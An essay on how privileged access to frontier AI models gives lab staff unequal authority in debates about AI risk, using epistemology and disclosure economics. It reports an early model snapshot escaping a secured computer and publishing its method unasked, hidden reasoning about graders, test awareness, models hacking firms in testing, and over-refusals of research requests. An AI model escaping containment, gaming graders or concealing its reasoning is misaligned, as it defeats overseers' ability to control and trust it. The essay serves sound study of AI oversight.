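# Privileged access to frontier AI models and unequal authority in the debate about AI risk

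## What laboratory staff can see and outsiders cannot

Privileged access to frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time, belongs mostly to employees of the companies that build them. They can use unreleased models and read test results, training records and internal documents that nobody else can examine. This access gives them epistemic authority in the debate about AI risk, meaning that others have reason to believe their claims without checking them. When these employees call a new model dangerous or safe, outsiders usually cannot check whether they are right. The outsiders include academics, independent safety researchers, critics and journalists, some of whom were studying AI risk before the companies existed.

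Claude Mythos Preview illustrates this difference. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to a limited set of partner organisations, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. A university researcher who doubted this could read a few companion papers and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests and safeguards in more than 240 pages. Unless the researcher worked with one of the partners, however, they could not question the model or repeat a test. An Anthropic engineer who agreed with the company had been able to use an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. With the right permissions, the engineer could presumably also read the transcripts of the incidents that Anthropic had summarised, compare the finished model with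 earlier versions, and ask the people who trained it what they had changed.

### The private evidence

Unreleased models are the most obvious thing that laboratory staff can see and outsiders cannot. Any argument about danger depends partly on what a model can do, and an outsider who uses the public version may be arguing about a weaker system. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that people familiar with both companies describe their unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, though the size of the gap is hard to establish.

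Staff also save copies of a model at intervals during training. These copies, known as checkpoints or snapshots, can behave quite differently from one another. All the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic adjusted the training several times to address such behaviour and judged the final version greatly improved. Someone who tests only that version cannot easily tell whether the changes removed the tendency or just made it rarer.

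Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. If a public model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, outsiders cannot tell from the refusal whether it has the knowledge, but staff can find out by asking the helpful-only version. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models and their developers' safety claims, gives the example of an unrestricted image generator in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. People who know that it can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene can distrust pictures accordingly, so they are harder to fool than people who do not know.

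Staff also see internal evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Companies publish many of the results, but they choose which. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

Incident logs record what goes wrong in real use, and those for Mythos Preview revealed risks that tests had missed. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. It admitted that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first gave staff the model, because its automated tests could not imitate well the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control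 Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after Anthropic had finished a review meant to catch it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could not have made the same correction until the company disclosed those incidents.

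Knowing how a model was trained helps people judge how far to trust other evidence about it. Developers reward models for passing tests, which can teach them to cheat. Anthropic automatically screened a significant fraction of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. In a small number of episodes, it found internal signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, though the model's written reasoning showed no trace of this. The company also disclosed an incident that could have inadvertently influenced how the model uses its written reasoning. Anyone who relies on that reasoning to understand what a model is doing needs to know about such incidents, and only the developer is in a position to learn of them first.

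Figures for computing power also help in judging how fast the danger is growing. Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, and *Over eight months of progress in two* tried to work out from the outside whether Anthropic had simply used more computing power, in which case the jump might be temporary. The essay guessed at about 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, but found no reliable estimates for recent models and had to leave the question open. METR later saw Anthropic's internal figures on compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's quickening progress up to October 2026. The two inquiries covered different periods, so METR's finding does not directly answer the essay's question, but it shows that internal figures can help answer questions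 of this kind.

Staff also have nontechnical evidence about how managers respond to bad news, which is visible mainly to the people who bring it. That response matters because safeguards depend on managers being willing to delay a product for them. Several employees of frontier companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company may slow down or hold back even when that hurts its own interests, and said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Someone who sat in the meetings would have a fair idea which account is closer to the truth, but outsiders have only the two statements to go on.

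### From training to release

The gap between insiders and outsiders opens long before a company announces a model. Developers first train the model on a very large body of data (pretraining), then train it further to act as an assistant, saving snapshots as they go. When a snapshot seems good enough, a small group of staff tries it, and then the company gives more employees access. Some outsiders may also get access before release, often only briefly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Finally, the company releases the model to everyone or to selected customers,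 or decides not to release it.

Anthropic let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. With Mythos Preview, it first limited the earliest usable version to a small testing group for 24 hours, while staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Wide internal use began after that. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models by the day most employees could use them. That day is a reasonable marker for the start of the model access gap, the difference between the models that insiders can use or study and those that outsiders can, although the team that trains a model sees it sooner.

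*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, which it defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. It cites GPT-4, which OpenAI had in house for six months before releasing it to the public. Within a company, access may extend to the whole staff, to selected teams, or only to a few people such as the leadership. In one of the report's two main scenarios, people lose control of a system that covertly pursues its own goals while it automates AI research. In the other, somebody uses such systems to accumulate power unnoticed, at the expense of democracy. Stix and colleagues also give reasons to expect weaker safeguards inside a company than outside it, though they call this part of their account speculative because almost nothing about internal practice was public at the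 time. A company hardens a public product to protect its reputation and please its customers, and it has less reason to do either for a tool that only its staff will use. Safeguards also tend to reduce capability somewhat, which gives staff a reason to do without them.

Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported in October on a Washington briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, that "internal safeguards have not been deployed", and that published evaluations may not represent how the companies actually use their models. Chan did not tie the warning to a particular case, but OpenAI had already acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off in a test during which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and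 data. Anthropic had also acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

These admissions concern tests, and testers have a reason to switch refusals off because they want to know the most a model can do. The admissions establish that a description of the public product's safeguards may not apply to the same model inside the company, but not that staff use models without safeguards for ordinary work.

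Releasing a model does not entirely close the gap either. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, share one underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's engineers had used the model on large software migrations before either version came out. An academic with a Fable account has access to the same underlying model, but not to the snapshots, the helpful-only version or the logs.

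### Skill, evidence and position

Listeners tend to confuse three sources of an insider's authority: skill, evidence and position. Skill is the ability to interpret evidence about AI systems, and people acquire it in universities and independent institutes as well as in companies. Evidence is what a person has seen, and it is the only one of the three that comes from privileged access. Position is the post or affiliation that leads others to listen to them.

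In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making models do what their developers intend) posted a warning that development was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe, quoting an essay by its chief executive. An equally trained professor could have posted the same warning and drawn far less attention. Part of that difference would have been fair, because the professor had not seen the unreleased models, and part would have come only from the employer's name.

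How much of an advantage insiders have depends on whether a claim rests more on evidence or on argument. Someone who has read the transcript is better placed to judge whether a particular model snapshot concealed its actions. Whether concealment will become more common as models grow more capable is largely a matter of argument, and on that question an insider has a much smaller advantage over a good outside researcher. Some insiders also lack access to the evidence. A company's sales staff, for example, may never see an incident log.

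Sharing evidence does not settle how to interpret it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic, including the private version of the risk report, which sets out the company's case for how much danger its models pose. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, the point at which AI's contribution to AI development calls for closer attention. Better access for outsiders would therefore remove one source of inequality, but people could still honestly disagree about what the evidence shows.

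### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplies the usual terms for different kinds of access to a model. A person with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. A researcher with a public account has this kind of access, and may see a request fail but cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

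White-box access lets an examiner inspect a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activity, and train the model further. Anthropic's staff used it on Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, they found internal evidence that the model was considering whether it was being tested, though it did not necessarily write this down. Someone reading only the outputs could have missed this, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

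Outside-the-box access covers the material around a model, such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a case from early 2026 in which Anthropic supplied an internal review of its risk report, some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from a staff survey on model use. A reviewer who has the survey questions, which could not be obtained by querying the model, can judge whether the survey supports the conclusion the company draws from it. There are intermediate forms of access too, and Charnock and colleagues have proposed graded levels for evaluators that also take account of the information supplied.

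### Five questions for any remedy

Publication, controlled access for researchers, evaluators inside companies and government testing could all narrow the gap, depending on their terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Five questions help distinguish these arrangements.

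1. **Who chooses the outsiders?** A company that picks its own examiners can pass over its harshest critics.
2. **What may they see?** Summaries that a company has prepared are weaker evidence than the logs and documents behind them.
3. **What may they run?** Outsiders who can run their own tests depend less on the company's choice of tests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.
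4. **What may they publish?** Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened.
5. **Who can check them in turn?** If nobody else can examine what the evaluators saw, the public has to trust the evaluators much as it previously had to trust the company.

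## How far to trust a claim whose evidence is hidden

Most of what anyone believes rests on evidence that someone else holds, so hidden evidence alone does not make it foolish to believe a laboratory's staff. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that if A has good evidence for a claim and B has none, B can still rationally believe the claim if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons. B's reasons concern only A and whether A has done the work needed to know, so they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of people relying on one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

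Hardwig concluded that a layperson who cannot follow an expert's reasons does better to defer than to work the matter out alone. Experts are in the same position for most of their own field. Hardwig cites, for example, a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

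Hardwig's argument applies only partly to AI companies. His layperson lacks the competence to judge the evidence, whereas a university researcher who studies deception in AI models may lack only the transcripts. Hardwig also wrote that bias or bad faith matters less among experts because they can test one another's arguments. Much of that protection is lost if only one company's employees can do the testing.

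The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) notes that scientists repeat only some of one another's experiments and take many results on trust. But when researchers announced that they had achieved cold fusion, other laboratories could try to reproduce the result, and they failed. The possibility of being checked gives people a reason to be careful even with claims that nobody ends up checking. That reason is much weaker for a claim about an unreleased model.

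Hardwig accepted that a layperson may sometimes refuse to defer to an expert, on the grounds that the expert may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, be unwilling to admit a mistake, or be covering for colleagues. Such objections carry more weight from a layperson than from a peer, who can check the evidence directly. When the evidence is secret, qualified critics are in the layperson's position, so they have a legitimate reason to bring up an insider's salary and shares. The company can answer these objections by showing critics the evidence.

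### Choosing between experts

Deference is little help when experts disagree, and Hardwig conceded that the layperson may then have to suspend belief. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a layperson can still have evidence about which expert to trust, and listed five kinds: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people able to judge expertise (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Secrecy weakens some of these kinds of evidence far more than others.

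Hidden evidence does the most harm to listeners' ability to judge a dispute by its arguments. Goldman pointed out that listeners who cannot follow a debate may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other answers none, and can take this as a sign of greater expertise. In a dispute over an unreleased model, however, an insider may leave an objection unanswered because they have no answer or because a confidentiality agreement prevents them from giving it, and a critic may do so because they have not seen the relevant log. Listeners can still judge arguments from public premises, such as those about where current training methods are likely to lead.

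Outsiders can still treat credentials as evidence of skill, but a doctorate does not show what evidence its holder has seen. Only someone who has examined the hidden evidence can include it in an appraisal, so outsiders end up transferring their trust to evaluators. Outsiders can also still consider whether insiders agree, although that agreement may be much weaker evidence than it appears, as the numerical example below illustrates.

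Secrecy hardly affects what outsiders can learn about a speaker's interests, since they usually know who employs the speaker and can often guess whether the speaker owns shares. It is harder to tell in which direction those interests would bias the claim.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which anyone there will be able to check on the day. Similarly, customers can check an employee's claim that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws once they get the model. Claims about danger are harder to check. If the company has since retrained the snapshot, no outsider will ever test the version the claim was about, and a warning that persuades managers to fix a fault also prevents the accident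 that would have confirmed it. Forecasting records help somewhat, but they measure judgement about the future of AI rather than accuracy about a particular test.

Goldman also compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror can ask whether each witness was there and had good eyesight without having any opinion about the crime. An AI company's employee often resembles the eyewitness more than the physicist, because much of the employee's authority comes from having been present. Outsiders can therefore ask whether the employee worked on the model, and whether they read the transcripts or heard about them from a colleague. A company could confirm the answers without revealing the transcripts' contents.

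A more pessimistic paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), argues for giving up the search for a way to choose between experts. It agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, because experts are significantly better trained. That is true of the general public, but outside AI researchers often have the training already, so they could assess the claim directly if a company gave them the evidence.

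### Whether secrecy breaks equality

Goldman's listener is an individual deciding whom to believe. The philosopher of science Helen Longino asks instead what a whole community must be like before its agreement deserves trust. Data never settle a theory alone, in Longino's view, because people need background assumptions to connect the two, and they tend not to notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. Criticism from people who think differently brings these to light. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), sets four conditions for such criticism to work:

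- The community has publicly recognised forums for criticism.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to that criticism.
- It has publicly recognised standards for evaluating theories and methods.
- Its members have equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement does not result from political or economic power or from the exclusion of dissenters.

Under the last condition, a person's authority on a subject can still depend on their training or record. Longino calls this condition "tempered equality of intellectual authority" in a later essay, *How Values Can Be Good for Science*.

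A secret test clearly fails Longino's condition of public standards. She holds that anyone, including people outside the community, may evaluate work against those standards, and nobody can do so without knowing how the test worked or what it found. Secrecy less obviously violates her condition of tempered equality. Astronomers who have used a large telescope know more about what it recorded than other astronomers do, and believing them does the others no injustice. For the same reason, an engineer who has read an incident log deserves more authority about that incident.

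The comparison fails because of who grants access. Astronomers usually compete for telescope time, which a panel of other astronomers awards. An AI company grants access mainly by hiring people, and it is a party to the dispute about whether its models are dangerous. Authority then depends on economic power, which Longino's condition rules out, and a critic whom no company would hire has little chance of gaining that authority. If a company instead chose people by lottery from all qualified researchers, showed them everything and swore them to secrecy, readers still could not check the results, so the standards would not be public. But the lottery would not favour any point of view, so most of the objection about equality would disappear.

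The seriousness of the breach also depends on what equality means. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, a paper about racist science, contrasts two readings of Longino. The formal reading requires that no individual or group enjoy greater privileges as such. Letting only employees examine a model fails that test, unless their greater access follows from training or a good record. On the other reading, which Hicks takes from the philosopher Kristina Rolin, equality is breached when prejudice about people's social identity undermines their intellectual authority. Dismissing a sound argument because its author has never worked at a frontier company is a similar wrong, although employment is not the kind of social identity Rolin had in mind.

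Secrecy alone violates the condition of public standards, and publishing the evidence would fix that. The inequality comes from the company's control over access, so letting someone other than the company choose the examiners would go a long way towards restoring equality.

Lively debate inside a company does not replace either. Longino warns that assumptions shared by everyone in a community escape criticism, and may even grow stronger because they have survived so much discussion. Fernández Pinto argues in *Commercialization and the Limits of Critical Contextual Empiricism* that two of Longino's four conditions have important limitations as a guide to current research. Commercial laboratories will probably never fully meet all four, but the conditions still help identify what a particular secret prevents.

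### One warning and three

An insider's warning can be informative even when outsiders cannot see the evidence for it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous property, such as a tendency to sabotage its users' work. An insider who has studied the model would have an 80% chance of giving a warning if it had the property and a 30% chance if it did not, perhaps after misreading a test. Among 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 80 harmless, and the insider would warn about 16 of the dangerous ones and 24 of the harmless ones. Sixteen of the 40 warnings would be correct, so a single warning should raise the outsider's estimate from 20% to 40%.

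Several warnings are easier to combine using odds. The outsider starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the model is dangerous, and each independent warning multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Three such warnings raise the odds to about 4.7 to 1, a probability of roughly 83%.

They have to be independent, however. Goldman showed why with a short derivation. If X has already warned, a further warning from Y multiplies the odds by this ratio:

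P(Y warns, given that X warned and the danger is real) / P(Y warns, given that X warned and the danger is not real)

If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change. The ratio is also 1 if Y repeats only 40% of X's warnings but is equally likely to repeat true and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The estimate therefore stays at 40% when three colleagues repeat the result of one internal test, however sincere and well qualified they are.

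A colleague's agreement can add evidence if the colleague examines the result critically. Suppose Y reads the transcripts and repeats 90% of X's true warnings but only 60% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and Y's agreement raises the estimated probability that a warning is true from 40% to 50%. When many employees voice the same fear, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026, the number of separate tests behind it matters more than the number of employees.

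Shared sources can cause the same problem as direct copying. Goldman observes that people in one field are often influenced by the same third expert, even if they have never influenced each other. Two employees who have never met may both have read the same internal memo. The same doubt applies to outside critics if they all take their arguments from a few well-known essays. On either side, a few people who reached their view independently can count for more than a much larger group that relied on the same sources.

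A warning based on more careful testing can be stronger evidence than warnings from several insiders. If an evaluator detects the dangerous property as often as the insider but gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the evaluator's warning would raise the original 20% to 67%. Warnings from two independent insiders would raise it only to 64%. But nobody has measured these rates for insiders or evaluators, so the outsider has to guess them from the kinds of evidence that Goldman lists. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 2% would move only to about 5% after the insider's warning, so two reasonable people can trust the same warning equally and still disagree.

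### What silence means

An insider's silence is also evidence. If the insider in the example is free to speak but says nothing, the outsider should lower their estimate from 20% to about 7%. Whether silence deserves that much weight depends on why people keep quiet, which economists have studied as the problem of voluntary disclosure.

In separate papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, buyers can learn it without a law requiring disclosure. Suppose five AI companies' private tests put the risk from their models at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The public knows these five figures but not which company has which, and each company wants to look as safe as possible. If all five keep quiet, the public assumes the average, 30%, for each. The companies at 10% and 20% can do better by publishing. That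 leaves three silent companies with an average of 40%, so the one at 30% publishes, and then the one at 40% does the same. Only the worst company has no reason to publish, and everybody can infer its result from its silence.

In practice, this reasoning fails in at least three ways. The most obvious is that disclosure can harm the company that publishes. A detailed incident log may help competitors or show attackers how to get around a safeguard. Suppose that publishing hurts a company as much as appearing 12 percentage points riskier. The companies at 10% and 20% still publish, but the one at 30% stays silent, because separating itself from the remaining group would make it appear only 10 points safer. The public then assumes 40% for all three silent companies, which is too high for one of them and too low for another.

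In a 1985 paper, Ronald Dye examined the case in which listeners do not know whether the speaker has any information to disclose. Suppose that each of the five companies has a 50% chance of having run the test, and that a company without a result cannot prove that it has none. Companies with bad results can then hide among those that never tested. With the same five possible results and no cost of publishing, the public should assume a risk of about 34% for a silent company, so a company that knows its risk is 50% benefits considerably from staying silent. Outsiders often face this problem with AI companies because they may not know which tests exist. Even a bare list of the tests a company has run would therefore make its silence about the results more informative. METR's right to disclose redactions helps in the same way, since readers learn that something was removed.

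Danger is often easier to demonstrate than safety, which puts honest companies with safe models at a disadvantage. A transcript can show that a model once deceived a user, but no document can prove that a model has no hidden goals. Companies with safe models and companies with dangerous ones could both publish long lists of passed tests. Readers therefore cannot infer guilt when a company fails to provide a proof that no company could provide.

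Individual employees have even less control over what they disclose. An employee who releases documents to support a warning may be fired or sued, so a lack of documents is only weak evidence that the warning is false.

### Whose interest a warning serves

Sceptics often treat warnings from AI companies as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very powerful. The opposite view is that a warning goes against the company's interests, because it invites regulation and puts off customers. People generally give more credit to an admission that harms the speaker's interests.

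Each reading implies a different false-alarm rate. If insiders benefit from exaggerating, they will warn about more harmless models. If the rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a warning moves the 20% estimate only to 29%. If insiders are punished for speaking up and warn only when they are sure, the rate might fall to 0.1, and a warning would raise the estimate to 67%. But punishment also silences people who have something true to report, which makes the absence of warnings less reassuring. If the insider warns about only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, a warning still raises the estimate to 67%, but silence reduces it only to 14%, rather than 7%.

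Marketing explains some warnings better than others. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding software flaws, which is also what a security firm would want to buy. Marketing is a somewhat plausible explanation for that warning, although the partner organisations could check the claim by using the model. It is a much less plausible explanation for an admission that a model broke out of a secured computer, or that the company had underestimated the risk when it first gave the model to staff, because customers don't want a tool that its maker cannot control.

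A company could still benefit indirectly from such an admission, by earning a reputation for candour or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Employees also have interests that differ from their employer's. A safety team may gain staff and influence when managers take a danger seriously, while a researcher with a large shareholding may lose money. Goldman notes that whole research communities can exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract outside funding, and that laypeople find this kind of bias especially hard to detect. Similar incentives can bias independent safety organisations, and critics who have built an audience by dismissing the danger.

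Reassurance is easier to interpret, because a company that wants to sell a model has an interest in calling it safe. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to fund studies of better drugs, so the figures do not prove bias. But company-funded studies so rarely reach unfavourable conclusions that a reader learns little about a particular drug from a favourable one. Other things being equal, an insider's warning that a model is hard to control therefore deserves more weight than the same company's assurance that it is safe.

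### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

The analyst Daniel Ellsberg thought that seeing more evidence could make people worse judges, though the argument so far has assumed that it makes them better. In 1968, before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, Ellsberg advised Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government. Global Dashboard's *How intelligence clearance turns you into a moron* (2010) reproduces the opening of that advice, in which Ellsberg told Kissinger to expect perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances higher than top secret.

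Ellsberg warned that when Kissinger listened to people without clearances, he would keep asking himself whether they would say the same after seeing the secret material. Ellsberg called this exercise so "torturous" that "after a while you give it up and just stop listening", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010). He had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. Kissinger would also have to lie to such people about what he knew, and would come to think of them only in terms of what he wanted them to believe. He would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world", even those with far more experience of a subject than he had. In his memoir, *Secrets*, Ellsberg compares secret information to the potion with which Circe turned shipwrecked sailors into swine, who could no longer speak or help one another find their way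 home.

This is one man's recollection of a conversation, and the comparison with AI companies is imperfect. Their researchers read published work and talk to academics, and much of what they keep secret concerns their own models rather than the world at large. But insiders in any field can feel the temptation Ellsberg described. An AI researcher can always suppose that a critic would think differently after seeing the latest model, and the critic cannot prove otherwise. Outsiders can watch how an insider handles an objection that no secret could answer, such as a flaw in the logic of a published safety argument. An insider who responds by appealing to private knowledge has probably stopped listening to critics.

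## How far ahead insiders are

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to express the value of inside knowledge as a length of time. He considers the private information he would normally get from a job at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. His median guess is that this information would help him make AI go well as much as staying where he is and knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later.

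Nobody has measured how far ahead insiders are. The AI company staff whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar median, but he would like someone to run a proper survey. The figure also covers only information, not the advantage of doing research with the newest models, and it probably understates what people learn by running their own experiments instead of hearing about other people's.

A lead of 2.5 months is a larger advantage when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every five months, models could complete tasks about 1.4 times as long after 2.5 months. If it doubled every month, they could complete tasks nearly six times as long.

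### What employees learn

Shlegeris thinks the most important private knowledge concerns safety practice. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave well, what tends to go wrong, and how the company prevents misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, because frontier companies have published very little about how they do it. It could also matter how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, for instance in judging whether a model might hide goals of its own. Some employees he knows changed their views on misalignment moderately after seeing inside information, while others told him it had made little difference.

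Knowledge of what models can do comes second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when the project already existed as Q*. By May 2026, Shlegeris thought competition had made such long delays rare. Insiders can also misjudge their own products, as when ChatGPT's success surprised the people who had worked on it.

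He ranks algorithms last. Models with downloadable weights are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less computing power, so the leading companies probably have few decisive secrets. He concedes that many of these models learned partly from the outputs of closed ones, which makes their developers look more advanced than they are. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and outsiders could have used them to predict progress.

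If this ranking is right, giving outsiders new models sooner would help them less than one might expect, because they would still lack what Shlegeris values most, knowledge of safety training.

His estimate is also for an unusually well-informed outsider. Shlegeris talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time, hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and is occasionally told things that sound like leaks of important secrets. An academic without such friends has to wait for publication, which may never come. Most outsiders would therefore need to see further into the future to match insiders, though nobody has estimated how far. Employees don't know everything either, because companies restrict some information to particular teams and staff have to wait for news of competitors like everyone else. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes somewhat more than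 half of the gap between a researcher like him and the company's chief executive.

He expected the lead to shrink for a while, as competition pushed companies to release models quickly, and then to grow when it mattered most. A company whose AI was speeding up its research might pull so far ahead that it no longer needed to release its best models. Less gossip might also get out. A two-month lead could then make much of an outsider's research irrelevant, and the public might hear about a decision only after it was irreversible. Regulation could counter this. A California law, SB 53, already requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

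### Five causes of the model access gap

Outsiders may also have to work with weaker models than the people whose claims they are trying to check. In a mid-2026 analysis, an outside safety researcher lists five possible causes of this model access gap and argues that closing it should be a top priority for outside safety groups.

The analysis is mostly about using models rather than studying them. A policy institute that wants AI to draft and criticise its work needs the most capable model available, but an ordinary account will do. Someone who studies how models learn to deceive may learn a lot from an older model, but needs white-box access to it.

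Insiders are furthest ahead when companies don't release a model at all. In late June 2026, the public could not buy access to the most powerful internal models at any price. The researcher expected models of the Mythos class to reach the public within weeks, but thought it plausible that no later generation would be widely available.

A release lag of a few weeks did little harm while each new model was only slightly better than the last, but it would do far more harm if AI began to accelerate AI research. The projections in the table below are based on the AI Futures model, which forecasts how AI might automate its own development. They show how much AI would multiply the speed of software research for insiders, and for outsiders whose models are three or six months older.

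| Projected date and stage | Insiders | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028: AI automates coding | 2.8× | perhaps 2× | perhaps 1.5× |
| February 2029: AI outperforms top experts | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029: superintelligence | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

In June 2028, insiders would work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders three months behind. By May 2029, with the same lag, they would work 20 times as fast. The researcher cautions that the table overstates the gap, because AI speeds up most outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research. The result also depends on the model's assumption of explosive growth. If progress stayed steady, a three-month lag would put outsiders at about the same disadvantage in 2029 as in 2028.

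The third cause is the safeguards on public models, since staff probably use versions without them. The researcher doubted that this would hold outsiders back much, though it might within a year. Some outsiders were already complaining that cybersecurity filters had obstructed work on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they cannot be trusted, and that Claude Fable had refused requests about unusual model designs. Another researcher did similar work for a day without any refusals, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

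The researcher was less worried about cost and rate limits, which could prevent outsiders from running a model as heavily as employees do. Prices will probably rise, but philanthropists could pay, and could protect themselves against the increases by investing in computing power now. The researcher was least worried about differences in elicitation, the techniques that get the best performance out of a model. Companies tune their models for tasks such as coding, and an outsider with the same model should get most of the benefit. Policy and conceptual work might benefit less from this tuning, but giving outsiders the companies' tuning tools would not necessarily fix that.

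### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was the clearest case of a model withheld from general release. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let a small group of organisations use the model to defend important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had access in early April and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June, when Anthropic expanded the programme.

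Anthropic chose partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose defenders, but it excluded safety researchers, however skilled or trustworthy. An institute that studied deception in AI models could not have qualified by improving its own security.

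In June, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public, but a government order took both offline until July. About four months passed between when staff first used Mythos Preview and when the public got lasting access to a model of the same class. This is longer than the 2.5 months Shlegeris estimated, but the public could read about Mythos Preview after six weeks, and his estimate covers all kinds of inside knowledge, including kinds that go out of date slowly.

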